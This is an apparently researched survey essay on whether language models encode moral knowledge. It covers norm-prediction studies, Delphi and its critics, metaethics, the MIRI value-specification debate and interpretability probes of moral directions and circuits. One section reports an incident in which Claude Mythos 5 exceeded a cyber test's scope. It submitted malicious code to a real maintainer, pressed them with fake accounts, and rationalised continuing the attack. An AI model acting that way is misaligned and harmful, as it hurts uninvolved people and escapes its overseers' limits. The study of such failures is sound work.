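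### The limits the researchers set

Schramowski and colleagues claimed to have found descriptive norm knowledge in BERT, meaning the norms of the people who wrote the training text, whoever they were. They did not claim that BERT understands morality. They wrote that such models do not offer "a view on what is actually right or wrong" and that nobody should use them for moral advice. By the time the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, they had replaced "moral dimension" in the original title with the more cautious "human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do".

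They also acknowledged that BERT has trouble with negation, that the direction inherits social biases from the training text, and that they could not recruit as broad a sample as they had wanted. Only five of the 234 online participants were in Africa.

Even if one accepts the whole claim, the moral direction offers less than a database of norms would. It gives one number for a phrase, but not who holds the norm or why. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked a model for the reasons.

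### Values, rights and duties from GPT-4

The ValuePrism dataset is based on 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgments. For each situation, GPT-4 generated a list of relevant values, rights and duties, with an explanation of each and a label for whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. For example, honesty opposes lying to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. The dataset has about 218,000 entries: 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties.

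This is much closer to a knowledge base. Each entry is practically a triple, such as (lying to protect a friend's feelings, opposed by, honesty), and a user can list, count and correct the entries. But as with GPTKB, correcting an entry does not change the model.

Three crowdworkers checked each entry in a tenth of the dataset. All three rated 91% of the entries as good and 87% of the support-or-oppose labels as correct. When asked to add anything GPT-4 had missed, they made a suggestion only 0.35% of the time. The researchers also looked for 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found 97.5% of them in the dataset. In a further study, 613 people from varied backgrounds, all living in the United States, rated entries for 100 situations, and the researchers found no significant differences between social groups.

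The ratings show that GPT-4 can name considerations that people recognise as relevant. They are weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because it is easier to approve a list than to think of what is missing. Sorensen and colleagues did not assume that GPT-4's answers were correct or representative, and warned that the answers might be limited to the values of majority groups. Some of the values may also come from training after pretraining.

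Knowing which values are relevant does not settle how much each one counts. The researchers trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on ValuePrism and used it to reach verdicts by adding up the values:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

Here R(v|a) is how relevant value v is to action a, and V(v|a) is how strongly v supports or opposes a. The verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels for 77.9% of a set of ETHICS scenarios. On Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social norms, they matched only 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for always giving the most common verdict. Adjusting the verdicts to the labels in that dataset raised the figure to 63.0%, so part of the problem was the choice of cutoffs between verdicts.

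Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who considered a value relevant. Kaleido had learned to predict which values GPT-4 would list for a situation, and that was a poor guide to which ones people care about.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on ValuePrism to answer from several moral perspectives. But a model that can list many values when asked may not use them when it judges a case. Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas, sorting the reasons both gave into 60 values. The models relied on a narrower set of values than people did, and matched people's judgments only where people largely agreed with each other.

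### Predicting what people will say

Asking a model what a particular group thinks tests descriptive norm knowledge more directly than asking "Should I kill time?", which names no group. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 places or occasions to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate some of these were on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. They then asked models to estimate the average American rating.

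GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings, and GPT-5's for 91%. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants were further off. But the comparison favours the model, because it was asked to predict the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who knows that most people disapprove of cursing on a bus, but doesn't mind it, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue that such ratings are largely reports of a shared norm, but they agree that future studies should give people the same task as the models.

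The models also made similar errors. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave an even lower estimate. The researchers suggest that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models' estimates were based on someone reading a book during the service. GPT-5, however, slightly overestimated how acceptable reading in church was.

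These figures are not directly comparable with BERT's 61%, because the questions were different and many concern manners more than morals. Still, they show that current models have detailed information about what Americans consider appropriate. The models capture differences between countries less well, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which covers 90 societies.

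### Moral labels without human examples

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had also been trained to answer requests, which leaves open how much a model learns about norms from pretraining. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, therefore used base models, and they gave them no human labels. A model had to mark claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of labels that fit together best in the model's own estimation. In outline, it maximises

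$$U = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}\big) - I$$

where x_i is a claim, y_i is its label, I is the number of contradictions among the labels and α sets the balance between the two terms. The program starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly labels or relabels a claim, resolves contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if U increases.

The researchers tried this on 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdworkers' moral judgments. When asked directly, the eight-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 did barely better than chance. With the coherence method, all four models agreed with the crowdworkers on at least 81% of the items, more than the chat versions of the same models did. On everyday moral judgments from ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for this Llama model and from 67% to 96% for the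 seven-billion-parameter Mistral.

This is the best support so far for Schramowski and colleagues' claim, since nobody selected positive and negative verbs and the models had only been pretrained. The gap between direct questions and the coherence method also resembles Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often hold facts they fail to recall. But both datasets had been public for years, so the pretraining data may have included some of the items with their labels.

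One result counts against the suspicion that the labels only reflect how pleasant a scenario sounds. In part of ETHICS, the task is to pick the more pleasant of two experiences, and the same Llama and Mistral models reached only 60% on it. But the two experiences are often close in pleasantness. In one pair, someone plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who either giggles throughout or gets tired enough to take a nap without whining. A model could easily distinguish pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones and still fail to rank these two.

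## The case that this is not moral knowledge

Alizadeh and colleagues tested base models on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which another group had assembled to teach a model called Delphi to tell right from wrong. Critics objected that Delphi had only learned what people say about conduct. People disagree about conduct, and they can be wrong even when they agree. Writers who worry about very capable AI have an older objection. They grant that a machine may know what people value, but point out that it may not act on that knowledge.

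### Delphi and its critics

Liwei Jiang, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built Delphi by further training a version of T5 with 11 billion weights on about 1.7 million human judgments from datasets such as Social Chemistry and ETHICS (*Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, 2021). A user could type in an action and get a short verdict. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save one's child as wrong.

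Human raters accepted up to 92.1% of the answers from Delphi, a model trained on moral judgments its developers had collected. They accepted 52.3% of the answers from GPT-3, which had no such training and was given no solved examples to imitate. Liwei Jiang and colleagues concluded that size alone does not give a pretrained model human values. If they were right, GPT-3 held few norms that could be looked up, and most of Delphi's came from the collected judgments.

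GPT-3's low score now looks like weaker evidence that it lacked moral knowledge. GPT-3 usually matched the majority view in Schramowski and colleagues' survey after seeing just two solved examples, and Alizadeh and colleagues extracted norms from base models without any human labels. These results suggest that GPT-3 scored low at least partly because it had trouble answering the questions, and that training on 1.7 million judgments partly taught Delphi to express norms that were already in its pretraining data.

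Delphi also made crude mistakes. Users soon got it to approve of genocide, provided that it made everybody happy. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, raised a problem that better accuracy would not fix. The training data record what certain crowdworkers thought about certain situations, but Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of the people we asked thought it was wrong". This turns a description of opinion into a moral verdict, and nothing in the training justifies the change. Even a perfect Delphi would only predict the majority's view. Talat and colleagues also worried about accountability, since a person who passes judgment can be made to answer for it and a program cannot.

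Delphi's developers replied that they had never meant it to be an authority. They argued that a machine that learns to treat people ethically has no more moral authority over them than a person who tries to behave well. They added that software would still involve moral choices if researchers refused to study machine morality, because a filter that removes hateful posts already applies somebody's view of what is hateful. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show whether Delphi's verdicts are correct.

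The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of people in the United States, and acknowledges its social biases and limited awareness of other cultures. This is a claim about descriptive knowledge of a named group's norms, and it concedes much of what Talat and colleagues had asked for.

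The developers also appealed to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics could start from people's judgments about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. But Rawls counted only stable, carefully considered judgments from people who were well informed, sympathetic to everyone involved, and had nothing to gain from the verdict. A crowdworker's quick label need not meet any of these conditions. Rawls also expected the principles to help settle cases where judgments conflict, which a model that only predicts judgments cannot do. The developers accept this to some extent, since the journal version explores combining learned judgments with explicit principles.

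### What a correct entry would be

Suppose an editor wants to add a verdict on eating meat to a moral knowledge base. The students in Schramowski and colleagues' survey were evenly split on whether it is wrong. The editor could easily write and check an entry reporting that split, but a verdict would be harder because it is unclear what would make it correct.

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. For them the entry is correct if it states the fact, and an even split means that about half the students are mistaken. (The fact may be complicated, for instance because it depends on how the animal lived.) Realists can still treat opinions as evidence. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is a good guide to the truth. If n people, an odd number, judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right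 with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. A larger survey is therefore more likely to produce a wrong majority when people tend to be wrong about the question, as most were about slavery in some societies. People also pick up moral views from the same families, religions and newspapers, so 101 answers may amount to only a few independent ones.

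The difficulty for the realist is that nobody can measure p. A researcher can check how often people are right about birthplaces by comparing their answers with birth records, but there are no such records of moral facts. This difference between LAMA and its moral counterparts is more fundamental than any difference in wording or scoring. LAMA's answer key came mainly from Wikidata, whose entries are meant to describe the world rather than people's opinions. The answer keys for Delphi and the moral direction consist of people's opinions, so a high score can show only agreement with those people.

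Some philosophers deny that there are moral facts. Error theorists hold that people who say "eating meat is wrong" are trying to state a moral fact, but that there are none to state. An accurate knowledge base could then record people's moral opinions, but would have no entries on what is right or wrong. Expressivists hold that someone who calls an action wrong is mainly expressing disapproval of it. On that view, an editor can endorse or reject a moral entry but cannot look up whether it is correct. It is also doubtful that a model with no attitudes of its own expresses anything by calling an action wrong.

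Relativism is the view most favourable to moral knowledge bases. It holds that an action can be wrong by the standards of one society and acceptable by those of another, so a good record of a society's standards would come close to a record of what is wrong there. But each entry in that record would have to name the society, which Delphi's verdicts did not. What people say about a particular case may also differ from the standards they hold, for example when they have a rule against cruelty but apply it only to dogs and not to pigs.

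A defender of moral knowledge in models can reply that people also learn most of their morals from what others say, and that if this ruled out moral knowledge, few children would have any. This answers those who object to text itself as a source, but not the realist's question about reliability, since a child can learn bad norms from other people as easily as good ones. Reliability depends on whether the learner can tell better teachers from worse ones, and a model's success in predicting the majority is no evidence that it can.

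### A genie that knows but doesn't care

The argument about acting on norms began before language models could answer moral questions. Its best-known statements come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" responds to the argument that such an AI would be easy to make safe. According to this argument, an AI that cannot understand the instruction to be friendly is too stupid to be dangerous, and an AI that can understand it only has to follow it.

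Bensinger replied that the argument leaves out an AI that understands the instruction but is indifferent to what its makers meant. He had in mind a program that starts with a formula for what to maximise and improves itself until it is far more intelligent than its makers. By then it may understand human values perfectly, but its behaviour is still determined by the old formula, which its makers wrote when neither they nor the program understood those values well. Telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough does not help, because that instruction also has to go into the formula.

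Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows how a formula can go wrong, using an imaginary machine that resets time until a specified outcome happens. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre. The machine throws her out of the building, because he didn't specify that he wanted her alive and unhurt. Adding a button for the user to press if he regrets the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because a falling beam kills him before he can press it.

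Language models, however, grasp requests like this one without a list of everything the user values. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument concerned what MIRI called value identification, which means producing a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, in a form that people can use. This task lies between understanding human values and caring about them. Barnett did not accuse the researchers of having thought that AI would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

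Understanding values is not enough to provide a "human value function" for another system to follow, since a machine that understands them might lie or say nothing. GPT-4 comes closer because anyone can describe an outcome to it and read its verdict, so Barnett expected that later models could serve as an adequate function. To show that MIRI had considered this hard, he cited its own writings, including Nate Soares's 2016 statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected, even if making an AI care about the result was as hard as ever.

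Barnett's argument is close to the claim that norms can be looked up in a model. It depends on access as well as storage, as does Calderon and colleagues' standard for knowing a fact. He used "adequate" to mean about as good as human judgment, so he set aside the realist's question of whether human judgment is correct.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's model of the world, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. In a later note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he denied that MIRI had ever expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding what people want. Neither reply fully answers Barnett, who had conceded that distinction and was asking about a function that people can consult.

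Other participants in the debate argued that the distinction matters because training corrects an AI's false beliefs but has no comparable way to correct its preferences. A system with false beliefs about people will predict them badly, and training will penalise it. But since a system can predict people equally well whether its preferences are right or wrong, one would expect a capable model to give good answers to moral questions whatever its aims.

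Another reply does address Barnett's claim. A judge may be good enough for a person with questions but not for a powerful system that searches for whatever the judge rates highest. Suppose a model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who asks about ten plans has a 0.1% chance of encountering such an error. A program that examines a million plans will encounter about 100, and if those plans are also the most effective ways to reach its target, it will tend to choose them. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, and noted that Yudkowsky's story refers to the judgments the user himself would make. That reading is fair, but human judgment has never had to withstand this kind of search either.

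It is also unclear how far Bensinger's argument applies to language models, because nobody writes a formula for human values into them. Training rewards some outputs over others, and researchers have to find out by experiment what, if anything, a model ends up pursuing. Barnett read the essay as a warning that a machine will care too much about the exact formula it received, which has no direct counterpart in a model without a formula. The gap between what a system can state and what drives its behaviour still applies to language models.

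Philosophers disagree about whether a gap between a model's moral verdicts and its behaviour is compatible with moral knowledge. Internalists about motivation hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If they are right, a model whose verdicts had no effect on its behaviour would not really be judging any action to be wrong. Externalists think a person can know that something is wrong and not care, so they see the gap as a defect of character that is compatible with moral knowledge. Most internalists allow that a stronger motive can override a moral one, as when people break promises they know they should keep, so a single bad action would not settle the question on either view.

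### A model that acted against its own answers

An incident in July 2026 shows what the gap can look like in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) stated in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

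That run alone does not show a model ignoring a norm it knew. During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated characters in the exercise, and someone who believes that may see nothing wrong with continuing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the original run just before the malicious submission, took the summary the model used to track its work, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each version of the summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

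With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack or prepared another in every run, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said it would do harm. This result depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three, all from Anthropic.

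The models may have failed to recall the norm during the task, rather than recalled it and disregarded it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This resembles cases in which a model can answer a direct question correctly but does not use the answer when the question is only implicit in a task.

The models may also have used bad arguments to dismiss the facts that made the norm apply. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real developers also use. All of them favoured the conclusion that allowed the model to continue, and Mythos 5 used them more than the other models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning"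 and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped to complete tasks, though they had no access to the training. On this account, the model was mistaken about whether anyone real was involved, not about whether it is wrong to attack real people.

One comparison does suggest that information about harm had little effect by itself. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. None of the 16 additions without this section had ever stopped it. An explicit ban thus had far more effect than strong evidence that a real person would suffer. But the ban may have worked partly by removing doubt about the facts.

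A single case can refute the assumption that a model which gives the right moral answer will also act on it, but it cannot show how common the problem is. AISI tried to measure this with 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work. All these results come from cybersecurity tasks with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when someone asks it for everyday help.

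The replays also complicate Barnett's proposal to use a model's answers as a guide to human values. In 25 of the runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step. The longer it had been working, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. So its answer to a factual question on which a moral verdict depended shifted as it worked on its task. A separate copy with only the evidence and no task to finish might give steadier answers, but someone would still have to make the working copy follow them.

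## Whether models represent morality apart from other judgments

A database of norms would have to distinguish "mocking a crying child is wrong" from "avoiding your host at a party is rude". Both criticise someone's conduct, but only the first does so on moral grounds. Schramowski and colleagues' direction put every action on a single scale, so it could not show this difference. It might have measured approval of any kind, or only how pleasant an action sounds.

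Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people represent morality apart from other judgments. Elliot Turiel argued in 1983 that people consider moral wrongs more serious than breaches of convention, and think them wrong even where an authority permits them. Others, including Jonathan Haidt, see moral judgment as one use of a broader ability to evaluate conduct. In a language model, researchers can also read and change the hidden states behind a judgment.

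### A direction for each moral concern

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models of 7 to 70 billion weights and the instruction-tuned version of each. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into types called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory holds that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm.

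The researchers used 1,325 one-sentence scenes, more than 200 for each foundation and about as many for a sixth category, breaches of social convention. In one scene for care, a teenager laughs at a person who is fumbling with groceries. GPT-5 mini wrote most of the scenes in the style of a published set, and people reviewed them. The direction for a foundation is the difference between two average hidden states:

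$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j$$

Here A contains the scenes for that foundation and B those that only breach a convention.

To check the directions on ordinary writing, the researchers scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, posts about a foundation scored a modest 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations away from comparison posts. Given one post about authority and one comparison post, the direction in a typical base model ranks them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 56% for loyalty and 50% for guessing. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. The results support only the claim that base models register something about each foundation before any instruction tuning, which is weaker than Yu and colleagues' description of the directions as "highly separable".

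The paper also describes the comparison posts inconsistently, as social-norm posts in some places and as non-moral posts in others. If they are non-moral, the Reddit check shows that models can distinguish moral topics from other topics, but not that they can distinguish morality from convention.

The researchers then steered the models as the models answered a psychological questionnaire about the foundations, with ratings from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings changed almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. The changes were often small. The slopes reported for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 imply that the strongest steering, a fifth of the hidden state's usual length, moved ratings by about 0.3 points in the instruction-tuned version and 0.1 in the base version. The researchers had also tried every layer and kept the one with the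 strongest near-linear response, so the 68-of-70 figure describes the best results of a search across layers.

Steering from authority towards care also changed answers to a different questionnaire, about general values, as predicted in 76% of cases. It changed political self-descriptions as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

These experiments show that the directions can influence answers, but a direction may represent a topic more than a moral concern. To find out what the directions consist of, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. They looked at the web text that activated the features closest to each direction. Some features fit the theory well, such as a care feature for descriptions of extreme suffering. But another care feature responded to advice on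 preventing cavities in children, and an authority feature responded to job titles like "assistant professor". These features show that a model represents what a text is about, but not that it represents whether anyone in the text did wrong.

### What six probes have in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared such directions with one another in three OLMo base models with 1.5, 6.9 and 7.3 billion weights. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate linear probe for each foundation, with liberty as a sixth. Each probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones that matched them in length, structure and topic. The probes classified nearly all of the 16 test sentences correctly, but 16 sentences are too few to measure accuracy precisely.

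The more interesting result is the angle between the probes' directions. If a model only registered that a text is about morality, all six directions would coincide and their cosines would be 1. If the foundations had nothing in common, the cosines would be close to 0. The average in the smallest model was about 0.26. One can picture each direction w_i as a common part s and a part of its own, u_i:

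$$w_i = \sqrt{c}\; s + \sqrt{1-c}\; u_i$$

If s and all the u_i are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the cosine between any two of the directions is c. At a cosine of 0.26, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six foundations, and the other three quarters are specific to its own foundation.

To see whether the common part is about morality, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between them was only 0.013. But this comparison makes it easy for morality to stand out, because tense and sentiment have little to do with each other, whereas care and fairness both concern how people treat one another. Probes for six emotions might overlap as much as the moral ones do. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common part could be the emotional or evaluative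 charge of moral sentences, and that ruling this out would require probes for pleasant and unpleasant content with no moral meaning.

The cosines also depend heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. When the non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for morality.

The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson estimated them again in the largest model, using a published set of scenes with five per foundation. The cosine between the new and original directions was 0.19 for care and 0.07 for authority. Both are lower than the average cosine of 0.41 that the same method gave between different foundations within the study's own sentences. Five scenes give a noisy estimate, which accounts for some of the mismatch, but these results make it hard to claim that the model has a single care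 direction.

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts how the foundations should group. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping, but the test could not have found one. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{6}{3} = 10$$

ways. Even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, it would have had a one in ten chance of doing so by luck, and researchers usually require less than one in twenty. The paper says this openly. Still, in the smallest model the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth out of ten at any layer.

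Yu and colleagues did not find the expected grouping either. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in all 14, loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable. The two papers differ on sanctity, which was far from the other foundations in 12 of Yu and colleagues' models but grouped with care at 10 of 16 layers in the smallest OLMo model. These results may not conflict, because the papers studied different models and one measured distances between labelled posts while the other measured angles between directions.

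### Moral content, any judgment or the word "morally"

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked which parts of a model produce a moral verdict. Suppose a model continues "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified", and a researcher finds a component that changes this answer. The component may respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct (including whether an act is rude or unwise), or to the word "morally", whatever comes before it. The researcher cannot tell which if the prompts are all about morality and all end in "morally".

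The researchers therefore wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens. The table gives one example of each kind, some of them shortened:

| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
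| Manners | Greeting your host at a party | Avoiding your host at a party |
| Taste | Trimming the hedges of an old mansion | Hacking the hedges of an old mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought |

Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four raters agreed with both the intended category and the intended better version. Of these, 80 are about morality, 107 are about the other four standards, and 40 don't judge anyone's conduct. The researchers showed each pair to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is" alone. A model's score for a phrase is the total probability it gives to 14 positive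 next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 negative ones.

They concentrated on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Much as Meng and colleagues did when tracing facts, they ran the worse version of a pair with one head's output copied from the better version, and recorded how much the score changed. If e_ih is the effect of head h on pair i, the head's share is

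$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

If three heads change the score by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their shares of the total change are 60%, 30% and 10%. Using shares avoids an error that can make almost any head look specialised for morality. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral descriptions. But the average effects were almost the same for moral pairs and for pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally". The apparent specialisation arose because the neutral descriptions differed from the moral pairs in wording and answer words as well as content.

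For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that had stood out most in that first search and divided their average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about other norms. If the heads were specific to moral content, this ratio should be well above 1, with or without "morally" in the prompt. It was 1.00 with the word (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads were not responding only to the word, because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

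These heads also contributed to the models' judgments. When the prompt ended in "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23% of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, the same replacement removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

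The heads also respond when there is no conduct to judge. A later test used pairs such as winning and losing a raffle, where something good or bad merely happens to a person. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same on these pairs as on pairs about other norms. Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general evaluation circuit, a set of connected components that handles good and bad of every kind.

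To check whether they had picked the wrong heads, the researchers chose ten new ones using half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio was again close to 1 in both main versions of the prompt. But when the models had to choose between options labelled A and B, removing the original ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs and seven on the other pairs. The circuit therefore matters mainly when the model gives its verdict in words like "good" and "wrong".

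### Features that follow the cue word

The word "morally" explained why most of the features that the researchers had found with sparse autoencoders seemed moral. These features responded to moral prompts and not to neutral ones, but only the moral prompts ended in "morally." When Liga and colleagues added "is morally" to phrases about harvests and other nonmoral subjects, the features responded 70% to 99% as strongly as they did to moral phrases. When the researchers removed the word from moral phrases, the response fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level.

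Other words at the end of the prompt show the same pattern. In the deeper layers, the typical response was about 79% as strong with "ethically" as with "morally", 50% with "socially" and 31% with "logically". When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence instead, the response was only 18% as strong, hardly more than with no moral word.

This is a reason for caution about any study that finds a "moral feature" by comparing moral prompts with neutral ones. It is weaker evidence about the models, because the autoencoders captured very little of the difference between the better and worse versions in a pair, so a model could have features for moral content that they miss.

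### What models know about the standard

The same models can tell moral matters from other matters. The prompt gave five example sentences and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". For 81% to 92% of the phrases, all 14 models ranked the standard the human raters chose above the other four, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

This information has a small effect on verdicts. In the eight models with up to three billion weights, the researchers estimated which direction in the hidden state makes words such as "morality" more likely later on. In seven of these models, removing that direction, or swapping it for the direction of another standard, made verdicts on moral pairs 2% to 11% weaker. Other verdicts weakened less or not at all. This test was exploratory, unlike the main tests of the heads, which followed a plan written in advance. Nobody has run it on the larger models.

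The best test of whether the information concerns morality or only topic used 23 matched cases. In one, "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" is a moral matter, while the same phrase with "your own seatbelt" is mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs picked out the moral version in 90% of these cases, even though both versions share a topic. But when the researchers disabled neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs, verdicts on the two versions usually weakened equally. Those neurons seem to respond to the danger described, regardless of who faces it.

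### Why the studies seem to disagree

Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson found distinct directions for different kinds of moral concern, while Liga and colleagues found that moral verdicts depend on the same heads as other verdicts. These results are compatible because a model can distinguish between kinds of moral concern and still use the same heads for moral and other verdicts.

The methods also subtract different things. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for how good the conduct is and one for whether it is a moral matter:

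| Phrase | Good or bad | Moral matter |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting a crying child | 1 | 1 |
| Mocking a crying child | −1 | 1 |
| Greeting the host | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding the host | −1 | 0 |

Liga and colleagues compare better with worse versions of an act. In the example, comforting minus mocking is (2, 0), and so is greeting minus avoiding. The moral number cancels out, so the moral difference is identical to the difference in manners. In the real models, the directions they computed this way for moral pairs and for other norms were similar but not identical, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94. Yu and colleagues compare moral violations with breaches of convention. Mocking minus avoiding is (0, 1), so good and bad cancel out and only the difference between moral and conventional matters remains.

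The cancellation is incomplete if moral violations are worse than breaches of convention, as most people think they are. If mocking a child scores −2, the difference becomes (−1, 1), and the apparent direction for care is partly a direction for how bad something is. Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their scenes with a program that scores sentiment. They found no general negative shift in the moral scenes, and those about loyalty were more positive in tone than those about conventions. But the program scores words, so it can miss how bad a betrayal is when the scene describes it calmly.

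Reblitz-Richardson compares moral sentences with neutral ones, which would score (0, 0). Subtracting a neutral sentence's score from that of a sentence about mocking gives (−1, 1), so neither number cancels. If most of the moral sentences describe wrongdoing, all six foundations would share the −1 for badness, and their directions would have positive cosines even if the foundations had nothing specifically moral in common. Badness alone could therefore account for the average cosine of 0.26.

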